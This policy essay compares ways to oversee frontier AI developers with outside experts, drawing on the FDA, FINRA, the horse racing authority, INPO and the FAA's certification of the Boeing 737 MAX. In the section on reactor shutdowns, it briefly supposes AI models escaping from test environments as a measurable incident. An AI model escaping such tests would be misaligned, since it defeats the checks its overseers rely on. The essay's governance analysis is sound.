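In the pathogen example, the agency would set how much a model may improve the novices' results. The developer would run the trial, as drug companies do, and the agency would examine the data and perhaps repeat part of the experiment. This takes far fewer public experts than running every test in a government laboratory. It also weakens one argument for the third-way model, because a state that lacks the staff to run the tests itself might still have enough to review them.

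| | China's registration | UK AI Security Institute | Drug-style agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The state | Nobody has set one | The legislature |
| Who writes the standard? | A committee of officials, state laboratories and companies | The institute designs its own tests | The agency |
| Who checks? | The company, then officials | The institute | The developer runs trials and the agency reviews them |
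| Who pays? | The company for its tests, taxpayers for the officials | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, and developers through fees |
| Who can punish a developer? | The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Nobody | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing a license, and the courts |
| Who can dismiss the experts? | The state | Ministers | The government |

### The objections

The FDA's slowness worries people in AI. Its target for a standard review is ten months after it accepts an application, and by then a frontier model may be out of date. But much of the delay in drug approval comes from waiting months for a drug's effects to show in patients. The British institute finished its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. Running an existing test on a new model is quick, but inventing the test and agreeing on what counts as a pass take longer. An agency would be slow if it had to go through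 a full rule-making process each time it changed a test. Congress could avoid much of this delay by requiring licenses by law and letting the agency update its methods through a faster process, though developers would then have less warning and less chance to object.

The main obstacle to hiring is the civil service's pay rules, which a legislature can change, rather than a lack of money. Apart from senior leaders, the British institute's staff earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and The New York Times reports that many turned down packages worth millions. Paying a hundred people the $800,000 that Mueller and Yoo cite for a new AI PhD would cost $80 million a year, a little less than the institute's present budget and a trivial sum for the US government. The institute has also recruited well without matching the companies' pay, partly because some people want to do this work.

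Conflicts of interest may cost more to resolve. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion. Few people would give up gains like that for a government job. Licensed private experts would have to make the same sacrifice to be independent, so conflicts of interest are not a reason to prefer them.

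Political interference is a better objection. An agency that can refuse a license can also punish companies the president dislikes or go easy on those the president favors. China's list of risks shows how easily a state can turn a safety test into a control on speech. CAISI lost the word "safety" from its name after a change of administration, and a president could close it without Congress because no statute protects it. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, published reasons for its decisions and appeals to a court would help. Using private experts also gives some protection, because an official who wanted a particular verdict would have to pressure the body that gives it. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a federal official would also control that body's license.

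Safety before use is harder to define for AI models than for drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, identifies several problems with the comparison. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition at a particular dose, whereas people use the same AI model to write poems, run companies and attack networks. Developers also change their models after release, and customers connect them to new tools, so it is not obvious when the result is a new product that needs a new license.

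The agency would also need to know which models to examine. A bill published in July by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that shows, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition would cover a dangerous model that used less computing than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. But a developer might have to test its model thoroughly to find out whether the law applied.

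Drug trials miss rare side effects too, so the FDA monitors drugs after approval and withdraws some of them. That works when harm builds up patient by patient. It works less well for an AI model that could contribute to a pandemic in its first month, and hardly at all if anyone can download and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

These problems would affect a licensed private expert as much as a public one. A mistaken refusal by a licensing agency does more harm, though, because it keeps a useful model from everyone, while an IVO's unfavorable report usually would not. That is a reason to require licenses only for the few models whose failure could be catastrophic, and to use lighter checks for the rest.

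### The bill blocked in the Senate

On September 29, 2026, the day the companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring federal safety reviews. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

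Forty-five days would be plenty of time to run a test like Zero Energy, but building one took the British institute five months. The board would therefore have needed a stock of tests ready before each model arrived, and a budget much closer to the British institute's than to CAISI's.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Another Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, called that same day for mandatory testing of models before release.

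Cruz argued that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and preferred a role for "independent judges". The phrase could mean expert assessors, like the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, or courts. Cruz also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored the bill, asked whether companies approaching some of the largest initial public offerings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested the industry could write its own rules, with some form of certification.

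Some senators had been considering stronger powers. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By the morning of Warner's request, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

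Warner promised to keep pushing the bill. Democrats will control the Senate from January, so they can bring it to the floor in the ordinary way, but they will usually need 60 votes to end debate, including some from Republicans. Cruz's objection suggests that a role for outside experts might be one of the Republicans' conditions.

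## Stockbrokers and horse racing: private rule-makers supervised by a federal agency

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a role for outside experts in a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. It would be a self-regulatory organization, which an industry funds to write and enforce the industry's rules, usually under a government agency. The proposal borrows from the American securities industry, where a federal agency supervises the organization that regulates stockbrokers. Stockbrokers have had such an organization since the 1930s, so there is a long record to judge. Horse racing has a newer one that has been in litigation for most of its existence, and its cases show how much power Congress can give a private regulator.

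### Google's single regulator

Any company that had developed a frontier model would belong to the FARO. Google would begin with the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, but it considers computing power a poor measure of danger. It wants to replace the threshold promptly with a test of how much a model can help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The test would cover dangerous models trained with less computing power, which the FRONTIER Act would miss.

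The industry would fund the FARO, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. The FARO could pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances, which would help with the hiring problem government agencies face. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google does not give the proportions, which could determine whether the companies controlled their own regulator.

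In the pathogen example, the developer, not the FARO, would set the limit at first. It would publish a framework with a 30% threshold, hire a professional audit firm to check each year that it had followed the framework, and attest to the FARO before each major release that it had complied. Once the FARO had adopted its own tests and limits, it could require auditors to check the models against them.

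It is unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Announcing the plan, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, said the body would "verify independent, voluntary audits". But the paper compares the FARO to bodies that write and enforce binding rules for their members. A stockbroker cannot decline an inspection, so a FARO with voluntary audits would be much weaker than the bodies it is modeled on.

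Google's conditions for the audits also favor the companies. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, the summaries that developers write about their models. METR's staff inside Anthropic can presumably see much more than that. Companies could also respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalized the report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO. Some secrecy is justified, because a list of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. But under the FRONTIER Act, the government and the developer would receive an IVO's report at the same time, and the public would get a redacted copy.

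Of the precedents Google lists, FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers, fits well, and so does the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the power grid. The American Medical Association does not fit, because it is a professional association that doctors can choose not to join, and state medical boards decide who may practice. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would deal with threats to national security and public safety, and Google would leave everyday uses of AI to existing laws, with some amendments, so the FARO would not handle a biased hiring system.

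### One body or several

Hadfield and Clark wanted several private regulators, and Google wants one. The main advantage of a single body is that developers can't leave it for a more lenient competitor. It can also run the same test on every model, which makes the results comparable, and collect incident reports from the whole industry. There may not be enough experts for several bodies, since Fathom expected only a handful of organizations to qualify in California.

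With only one regulator, the government loses its best way of judging the experts. An agency that supervises five regulators can give each of them a model with a hidden flaw and see which ones find it. If there is only one regulator and it misses the flaw, the agency can't tell whether the regulator was careless or the flaw was too hard to find. The threat of dismissal is also less credible, because no other regulator could take over the work.

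The securities industry once had two main bodies overseeing brokers, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. A firm that belonged to both had to follow both rulebooks, so the two did not compete by offering more lenient rules. In 2007 they merged their oversight to form FINRA, partly to end the duplication.

Google's proposal would keep some competition, because developers would choose among audit firms. An auditor could still overlook a failed test to please a client, but if the FARO had written the test, the auditor could not substitute an easier one. For frontier AI, this seems a better division of labor than a full market of regulators. Hadfield and Clark themselves doubt that such a market can survive with only two or three customers, and the frontier has roughly that many.

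A single body would have a different problem in a small industry, though. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. If a FARO had six members that split its $120 million annual cost equally, each developer would pay $20 million, and the FARO would lose a sixth of its budget if one left or refused to pay. Compulsory fees set by a formula would remove most of that threat, but six companies could still agree on what they wanted from their regulator far more easily than 3,000 could.

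### How FINRA makes a rule

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit corporation that oversees more than 600,000 brokers. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. Members' fees supply most of its income, which exceeds $1 billion a year. On its board, public governors, who have no significant business ties to the industry, must outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, appoints none of the governors.

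One of FINRA's rules protects elderly customers from theft. Before the rule, a broker who suspected that a nephew was emptying an 80-year-old's account could get into trouble for refusing to send the money. In October 2015 FINRA published a draft rule that would let firms delay such payments, and asked for comments. It revised the draft and filed it with the SEC a year later. The SEC published the proposal for further comment and approved an amended version in February 2017. Since February 2018, a firm that reasonably suspects exploitation has been able to hold a payment for up to 15 business days, and for another 10 if its own review supports the suspicion.

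The process took 16 months from draft to approval and another year before the rule took effect. That is reasonable for a rule about elderly investors, but a test of an AI model could be out of date by then. Most of the 16 months went on FINRA's own consultation, however, and the SEC took less than four months. By law, the SEC has to decide within 45 days of publishing a proposal, although it can extend this to as much as 240 days in a contested case. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved, so an overseer with too few staff could approve rules without having decided to.

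Besides approving or rejecting the rules FINRA proposes, the SEC can repeal or rewrite any FINRA rule on its own initiative. It can also restrict FINRA's activities, remove a director for serious misconduct, or revoke FINRA's registration, though revoking it would leave the SEC with thousands of firms to supervise.

### How FINRA punishes a broker

John Saad, a manager at a brokerage in Atlanta, claimed expenses in 2006 for a business trip he had not taken, and forged the receipts. His employer fired him. FINRA's enforcement staff brought a complaint, and a hearing panel barred him from the industry for life. Saad appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, which upheld the bar in 2009. He then appealed to the SEC, which must reach its own conclusions about a case and can reduce a penalty but not increase it. The SEC upheld the bar in 2010.

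Saad could then appeal to an ordinary federal court. The appeals court in Washington sent the case back in 2013 because the SEC had not properly considered circumstances in his favor, including the severe stress he had been under. In 2017 it sent the case back again for the SEC to reconsider whether a lifetime bar was a legitimate way to protect investors or merely a punishment. It upheld the bar in 2020, 14 years after the false claims.

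The case shows that a private regulator can give people a fair hearing and that public bodies can check its work, even in a dispute over one man's travel expenses. But under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC does not automatically suspend a bar or an expulsion. A broker who eventually wins may have been out of work for years, and a firm that wins may no longer exist.

FINRA uses these powers often. In 2019 it brought about 850 disciplinary actions, barred about 350 people, suspended more than 400, expelled six firms and imposed roughly $40 million in fines. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, then its largest penalty. An industry-funded body does punish its own members, at least in the case of brokers, contrary to a common suspicion.

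It is more doubtful that the punishments deter enough misconduct. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a history of misconduct. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. To its credit, FINRA collects and publishes the records used in the study, but it also let many of these people keep working.

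### The fraud that everyone missed

Bernard Madoff, whose firm was a member of FINRA, ran the largest investment fraud in history. He pretended to invest his clients' money and paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Madoff had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange and had served on the NASD's board of governors.

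FINRA appointed a special committee to find out why its examiners had missed the fraud. The committee reported in 2009 that the examiners had visited the firm regularly to check its trading business, but the fraud was in its investment advisory business. Congress had made the SEC, not FINRA, responsible for investment advisers. Even so, the committee thought the examiners had seen several facts worth pursuing.

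The committee was harsher about another fraud, in which Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion in bogus certificates of deposit from an offshore bank, largely through a brokerage that FINRA supervised. FINRA received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, but its staff failed to pursue them fully, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities, and therefore that FINRA had jurisdiction.

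The SEC, the public overseer, did no better. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992, some very detailed. The agency sent inexperienced staff to investigate, and they caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. They never checked with an independent party that his trades had taken place. Records from the central depository, where American stock trades settle, would have shown that hardly any had.

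The government agency had clearer authority over Madoff's fraud and better warnings of it, so it would be unfair to blame his success on self-regulation. The reviews are more useful as a guide to what an examiner of AI companies needs. First, it needs jurisdiction over the whole company. Google's paper covers how developers build and test models, but the attestation to the FARO comes only before a release, and the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during testing. The examiner also needs evidence prepared by someone other than the company. In the pathogen example, the auditor should get the results directly from the laboratory that ran the trial with the novices, which Google's predefined documents would not guarantee.

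### The limit on private power

The US Constitution restricts how much of FINRA's power Congress could give to a private AI regulator. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may not give a private body unsupervised governmental authority. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a private body may assist the government, but a federal agency must rank above it and keep "authority and surveillance" over its work.

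The doctrine comes mainly from two cases about coal. A 1935 law let the largest producers and their miners agree on wages and hours that would bind every other producer in the district. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave public power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. Congress then passed a law letting boards of coal producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

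In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court showed how little the agency has to do. American phone companies pay into a fund that makes service affordable, and a private nonprofit estimates how much the fund will need. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget, and uses its estimates to set the companies' contributions. The challengers said that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. For the Court, it was enough that the recommendations could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given."

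### Horse racing's three trips to court

According to SCOTUSblog, more than 400 thoroughbreds died from racing-related injuries in the United States in 2019, a much higher rate than in Europe or Asia. Congress responded in 2020 with the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which had a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. One rule limits jockeys to six strikes of the whip per race. The racing industry funds the Authority, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees it.

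The Authority reported that 0.90 horses died per 1,000 starts in 2024 at tracks under its rules, compared with 1.76 at other American tracks. The tracks also differ in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Still, the FTC can count horse deaths every year, which is a much better measure of a regulator's work than anything available for engineered pandemics.

Under the original act, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute and could not rewrite one it disliked. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this made the Authority the real lawmaker and struck the act down. Congress amended it the following month. In the Fifth Circuit's next opinion in the case, *Natl Horsemen's Benevolent v. Black*, Duncan explains that the FTC could now "abrogate, add to, or modify" the Authority's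 rules. This is close to the SEC's power over FINRA. Both the Fifth Circuit and the Sixth, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, accepted that the amendment fixed the problem with the rules.

The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate people, fine them and sue them in federal court. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that this was executive power that the FTC did not control. The Eighth Circuit ruled for the Authority, and the Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold in October 2024, as Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* recounts. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told three appeals courts, including these two, to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

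The Sixth and Fifth Circuits reconsidered and reached the same conclusions as before. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the act in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* because the FTC has the final say on the most important rules and penalties. "Sometimes government works," Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote, as Courthouse News reported. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) issued its third opinion in the dispute, which reissued its earlier decision and said that *Consumers' Research* made no difference.

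Suppose the Authority suspends a trainer for doping a horse. The trainer can appeal to an administrative law judge and then ask the FTC to review the case, but the suspension takes effect at once unless the judge or the FTC pauses it. The Fifth Circuit thought this review came too late, because the FTC has no say in whether to investigate or charge the trainer, who might settle just to end the matter. The Sixth Circuit gave more weight to powers the FTC could choose to use, such as writing a rule that requires the Authority to get permission before bringing any case. The challengers also had to show that the act was invalid in every possible application, which is a hard standard to meet.

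The Sixth Circuit has the better argument on the statute as a whole, because the FTC can write a rule giving itself the control that the Fifth Circuit finds missing. But the Fifth Circuit has a point about the trainer, who gets no benefit from that rule until the FTC writes it. The FTC could settle much of the dispute by doing so.

Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to step in, and the petitions were still pending in September. In its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the Justice Department describes the Authority as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC in enforcing the law. The case is mostly about whether "assists" is accurate.

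FINRA has had a similar setback. In 2022 a hearing panel ordered Alpine Securities, a small Utah brokerage, to stop charging customers improper fees. FINRA's staff later accused the firm of breaking the order more than 35,000 times and began an expedited case to expel it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An expelled firm would probably close before the SEC could review its case, so FINRA's decision would in practice be final. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue and did not decide whether FINRA's structure as a whole is constitutional.

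### Two ways to write an AI standard

Suppose Congress required every developer to obey any standard as soon as the FARO published it. The FARO's board, which includes executives from the largest developers, decides that a model may improve novices' results in the laboratory by no more than 30%. It also requires a trial with 1,000 volunteers. The trial costs $20 million, which the established companies can afford but a new competitor can't.

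This design would almost certainly be unconstitutional because, like the 1935 coal law, it would let established companies make binding rules for a rival. Removing the executives from the board would make the rule fairer, but a private body would still have federal lawmaking power that no agency supervised. Letting an agency dismiss the board would probably not be enough either, because the agency would still have no say over the rule.

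Now suppose the FARO has to send its draft to the Commerce Department, which publishes it for comment and can approve, reject or rewrite it. The startup can tell the department that 200 volunteers would be enough. The standard becomes binding only if the department approves it. Under *Sunshine Anthracite* and *Consumers' Research*, courts should uphold this design, even if the department approved every draft.

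The legal requirement is therefore weaker than the accountability the third-way model is meant to provide. The Constitution requires only that the agency have the power to refuse a standard, even if nobody there can tell a good standard from a bad one. A department that approved every draft unread would satisfy the Supreme Court, but it would not hold the experts accountable in Bovens's sense. For real accountability, Congress would have to fund staff who could design a trial like the FARO's themselves.

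Waiting for approval takes time, and speed is one of the reasons for using private experts. Securities law compromises by letting FINRA put some changes, such as new fees and minor procedural rules, into effect as soon as it files them, after which the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. Congress could let the FARO make routine updates to an AI test the same way, such as replacing leaked questions, and keep prior approval for new tests and new limits. The legal risk would grow as the updates became less routine, because they would bind developers before any official had agreed to them.

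Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a private body should not be able to penalize a developer by keeping its only model off the market before an official has reviewed the decision, since the delay could ruin the company. But if the model might help someone start a pandemic, waiting months for a review could be worse. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by having the IVO's private experts refer evidence of an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an order immediately.

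If Congress adopted Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, they would be harder to reconcile with these cases. Their private regulators would impose requirements and fines without a public agency approving each one. Hadfield and Clark base these powers partly on a contract, but the law would require the company to sign one with some regulator. The Fifth Circuit would very likely object, and the Sixth might too unless the licensing agency could overrule individual decisions. Ball's voluntary version is safer because a developer that dislikes a private body's standards can leave. The doctrine restricts only the federal government, so a state that adopted either version would mainly have to consider its own constitution.

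| | Google's FARO | FINRA | Horseracing Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The FARO, with advice from federal experts | Congress | Congress |
| Who writes the standard? | Each developer at first, later the FARO | FINRA, with SEC approval | The Authority, with FTC approval |
| Who checks? | Audit firms | FINRA's examiners, and the SEC | The Authority and a private anti-doping agency |
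| Who pays? | The industry | Member firms | The racing industry |
| Who can punish? | The FARO, but Google lists no penalties | FINRA, subject to SEC review | The Authority, subject to FTC review |
| Who can dismiss the expert body? | Not specified | The SEC, by revoking its registration | Only Congress, by changing the law |

### Who controls the overseer

The FCC appoints the board of the nonprofit that helps run its phone fund. Giving an AI agency the same power over the FARO's board would make the FARO more clearly subordinate, but might turn it into part of the government. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the passenger railroad Amtrak was a government body for free speech purposes, because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

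If the courts treated a FARO that way, its directors might have to be appointed like federal officers, normally by the president with the Senate's consent. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry 2026, Cato Institute) argues that this should apply to any private entity to which Congress has given government power. On that view, calling the FARO private would not exempt it. Congress could lower the risk by limiting the FARO to advice and testing and leaving binding rules and penalties to an agency.

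That agency will probably answer to the president more directly than the FTC and SEC once did. Congress had protected the heads of such agencies from dismissal so that they could make unpopular decisions. The Supreme Court ruled those protections unconstitutional in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. In *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, Somin (2026) considers whether opponents could now argue that the agencies themselves are illegal, since Congress meant them to be independent.

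The ruling makes political interference a bigger concern for an AI regulator. The nondelegation cases require an official who can overrule the experts, and the president can now fire that official for refusing to do so. A president who wanted a favored company's model approved could press the agency to reject the FARO's standard or cancel its penalty. Congress can't prevent this by making the FARO independent of the agency, because the FARO would then lose the supervision that makes it lawful. Congress could require the agency to publish the experts' original recommendation and its reasons for departing from it, and let a court review those reasons, though the president could still get the decision he or she wanted.

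## Nuclear power and aircraft certification: private checks behind a state regulator

FINRA and the Horseracing Authority write rules that a federal agency has to approve. In nuclear power and aviation, federal agencies write the binding rules but leave much of the checking to private experts. Engineers from one utility inspect another's reactors, and aircraft manufacturers' own employees certify parts of new planes on the government's behalf. American reactors have run far more safely since the utilities' inspections began. But Boeing employees helped certify the 737 MAX, and two of these planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

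### Inspections by other utilities

On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough. It told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member.

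The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, fines their operators and can shut reactors down. INPO sets objectives above the NRC's legal minimum and lets each utility decide how to meet them. At the time of the Government Accountability Office's review, an INPO team that included engineers on loan from other utilities visited each plant about once every 17 months. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5.

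Chief executives must attend a meeting about these evaluations, and those whose plants perform poorly have to answer for it, according to Claims Journal (2010). Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session that ranks the plants from best to worst. The chairman of American Electric Power said in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at the company's two Michigan reactors, but was less sure about two of its coal units in Ohio.

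A bad evaluation can also cost money. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement power. Insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

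### Why the utilities accepted it

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Joseph Rees, who argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that Three Mile Island had convinced executives that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. The Price-Anderson Act also gives reactor operators a direct financial stake. As Reddy explains in an essay on AI liability, every operator has to help pay for a major accident at anyone's plant once the private insurance runs out. The bill could exceed $150 million per reactor.

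Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, made serious changes only after the NRC shut the plant down. The NRC did so in March 1987, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told Philadelphia Electric that its management was to blame, and by the following spring the company's president and chief executive had both left.

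Private and government inspectors can also miss the same danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while INPO and the NRC inspected the plant. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to limit the cost to the company.

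### The fall in emergency shutdowns

INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, gave some figures to the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010:

| | Early 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor | About seven a year | None |
| Share of its capacity a typical reactor used | 63% | Over 91% |
| Workers' collective radiation exposure | About six times the 2010 level | |

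An automatic shutdown means a reactor's safety system has worked, but something has usually gone wrong first. In the early 1980s the United States had about 70 reactors, which averaged seven shutdowns each per year, or nearly 500 in total. That was enough to measure progress without waiting for meltdowns. Escapes from test environments might serve the same purpose for frontier AI, but a developer has to notice an escape and then report it, while a reactor shutdown is impossible to overlook.

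INPO's contribution to the improvement is hard to measure because every utility joined, which leaves no comparison group. A 1998 MIT study that Camacho cites modeled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Other explanations are also plausible. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, credits the utilities and a strong NRC as well as INPO. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to identify each plant's faults, and to the stricter enforcement that followed the accident.

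The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that electricity deregulation and the consolidation of reactors under fewer owners raised operating performance by about 10%, mostly through fewer and shorter outages. INPO inspected both the affected reactors and the others, so it can't explain the difference between them. INPO probably accounts for a good share of the earlier gains, but nobody knows how much.

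### Secret reports

The public can't read INPO's evaluations. INPO officials told GAO that publishing them would make utilities less candid, more defensive, and inclined to satisfy the rules instead of exceeding them. This is plausible, since an engineer will admit more to a colleague from another plant than to a newspaper. A federal court accepted a similar argument in 1990 and let the NRC keep INPO's reports on safety incidents confidential.

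Secrecy, however, can keep the public from learning about safety problems. GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC chose not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In one case, three plants had set their relief valves incorrectly, which could have disabled a safety system. INPO told other utilities about the problem but not the people living near the plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

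The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations, but they could not keep copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. These limits were meant to keep the two systems separate, and GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO instead of doing its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

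The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The public can't check this claim, though it may well be true. If the NRC inspects less, it will also have less evidence of its own for judging INPO.

INPO's coverage may shrink as well. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier program by April 2026, though several others said they might join later. An accident at one of these startups could damage the whole industry, but that risk has not yet persuaded most of them to join.

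### Boeing employees acting for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety requirements for aircraft and decides whether a new design meets them. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, it authorizes some manufacturers, including Boeing, to do much of this checking through an internal unit. Boeing proposes a plan for showing that each system complies, and the FAA chooses which plans to review itself and which to delegate. For the delegated plans, authorized representatives, whom Boeing employs and pays, examine the evidence and approve it on the FAA's behalf.

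About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this organization, according to Gates (2021), *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA office that oversaw them had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, which is one engineer or manager for every 60 Boeing employees. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the FAA had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification to Boeing by 2016.

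The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

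The following history comes mainly from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote:

| | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic | The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew told the agency |
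| 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training; a representative agreed | No evidence that the representative told the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version that also worked at low speeds | Hours later, officials who did not know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
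| Later in 2016 | A representative had raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The representative did not pass on these concerns, but the FAA's test pilots knew about the new version |

Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to such a failure within four seconds. The FAA first planned to review MCAS itself but delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The FAA certified the plane in March 2017.

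On October 29, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died. The FAA's engineers fully understood the software only after this crash. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor led to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

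### What the investigators concluded

The House committee's staff blamed Boeing's design and secrecy, as well as "regulatory capture" at the FAA. They found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favor, including on lightning protection for another plane, the 787. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

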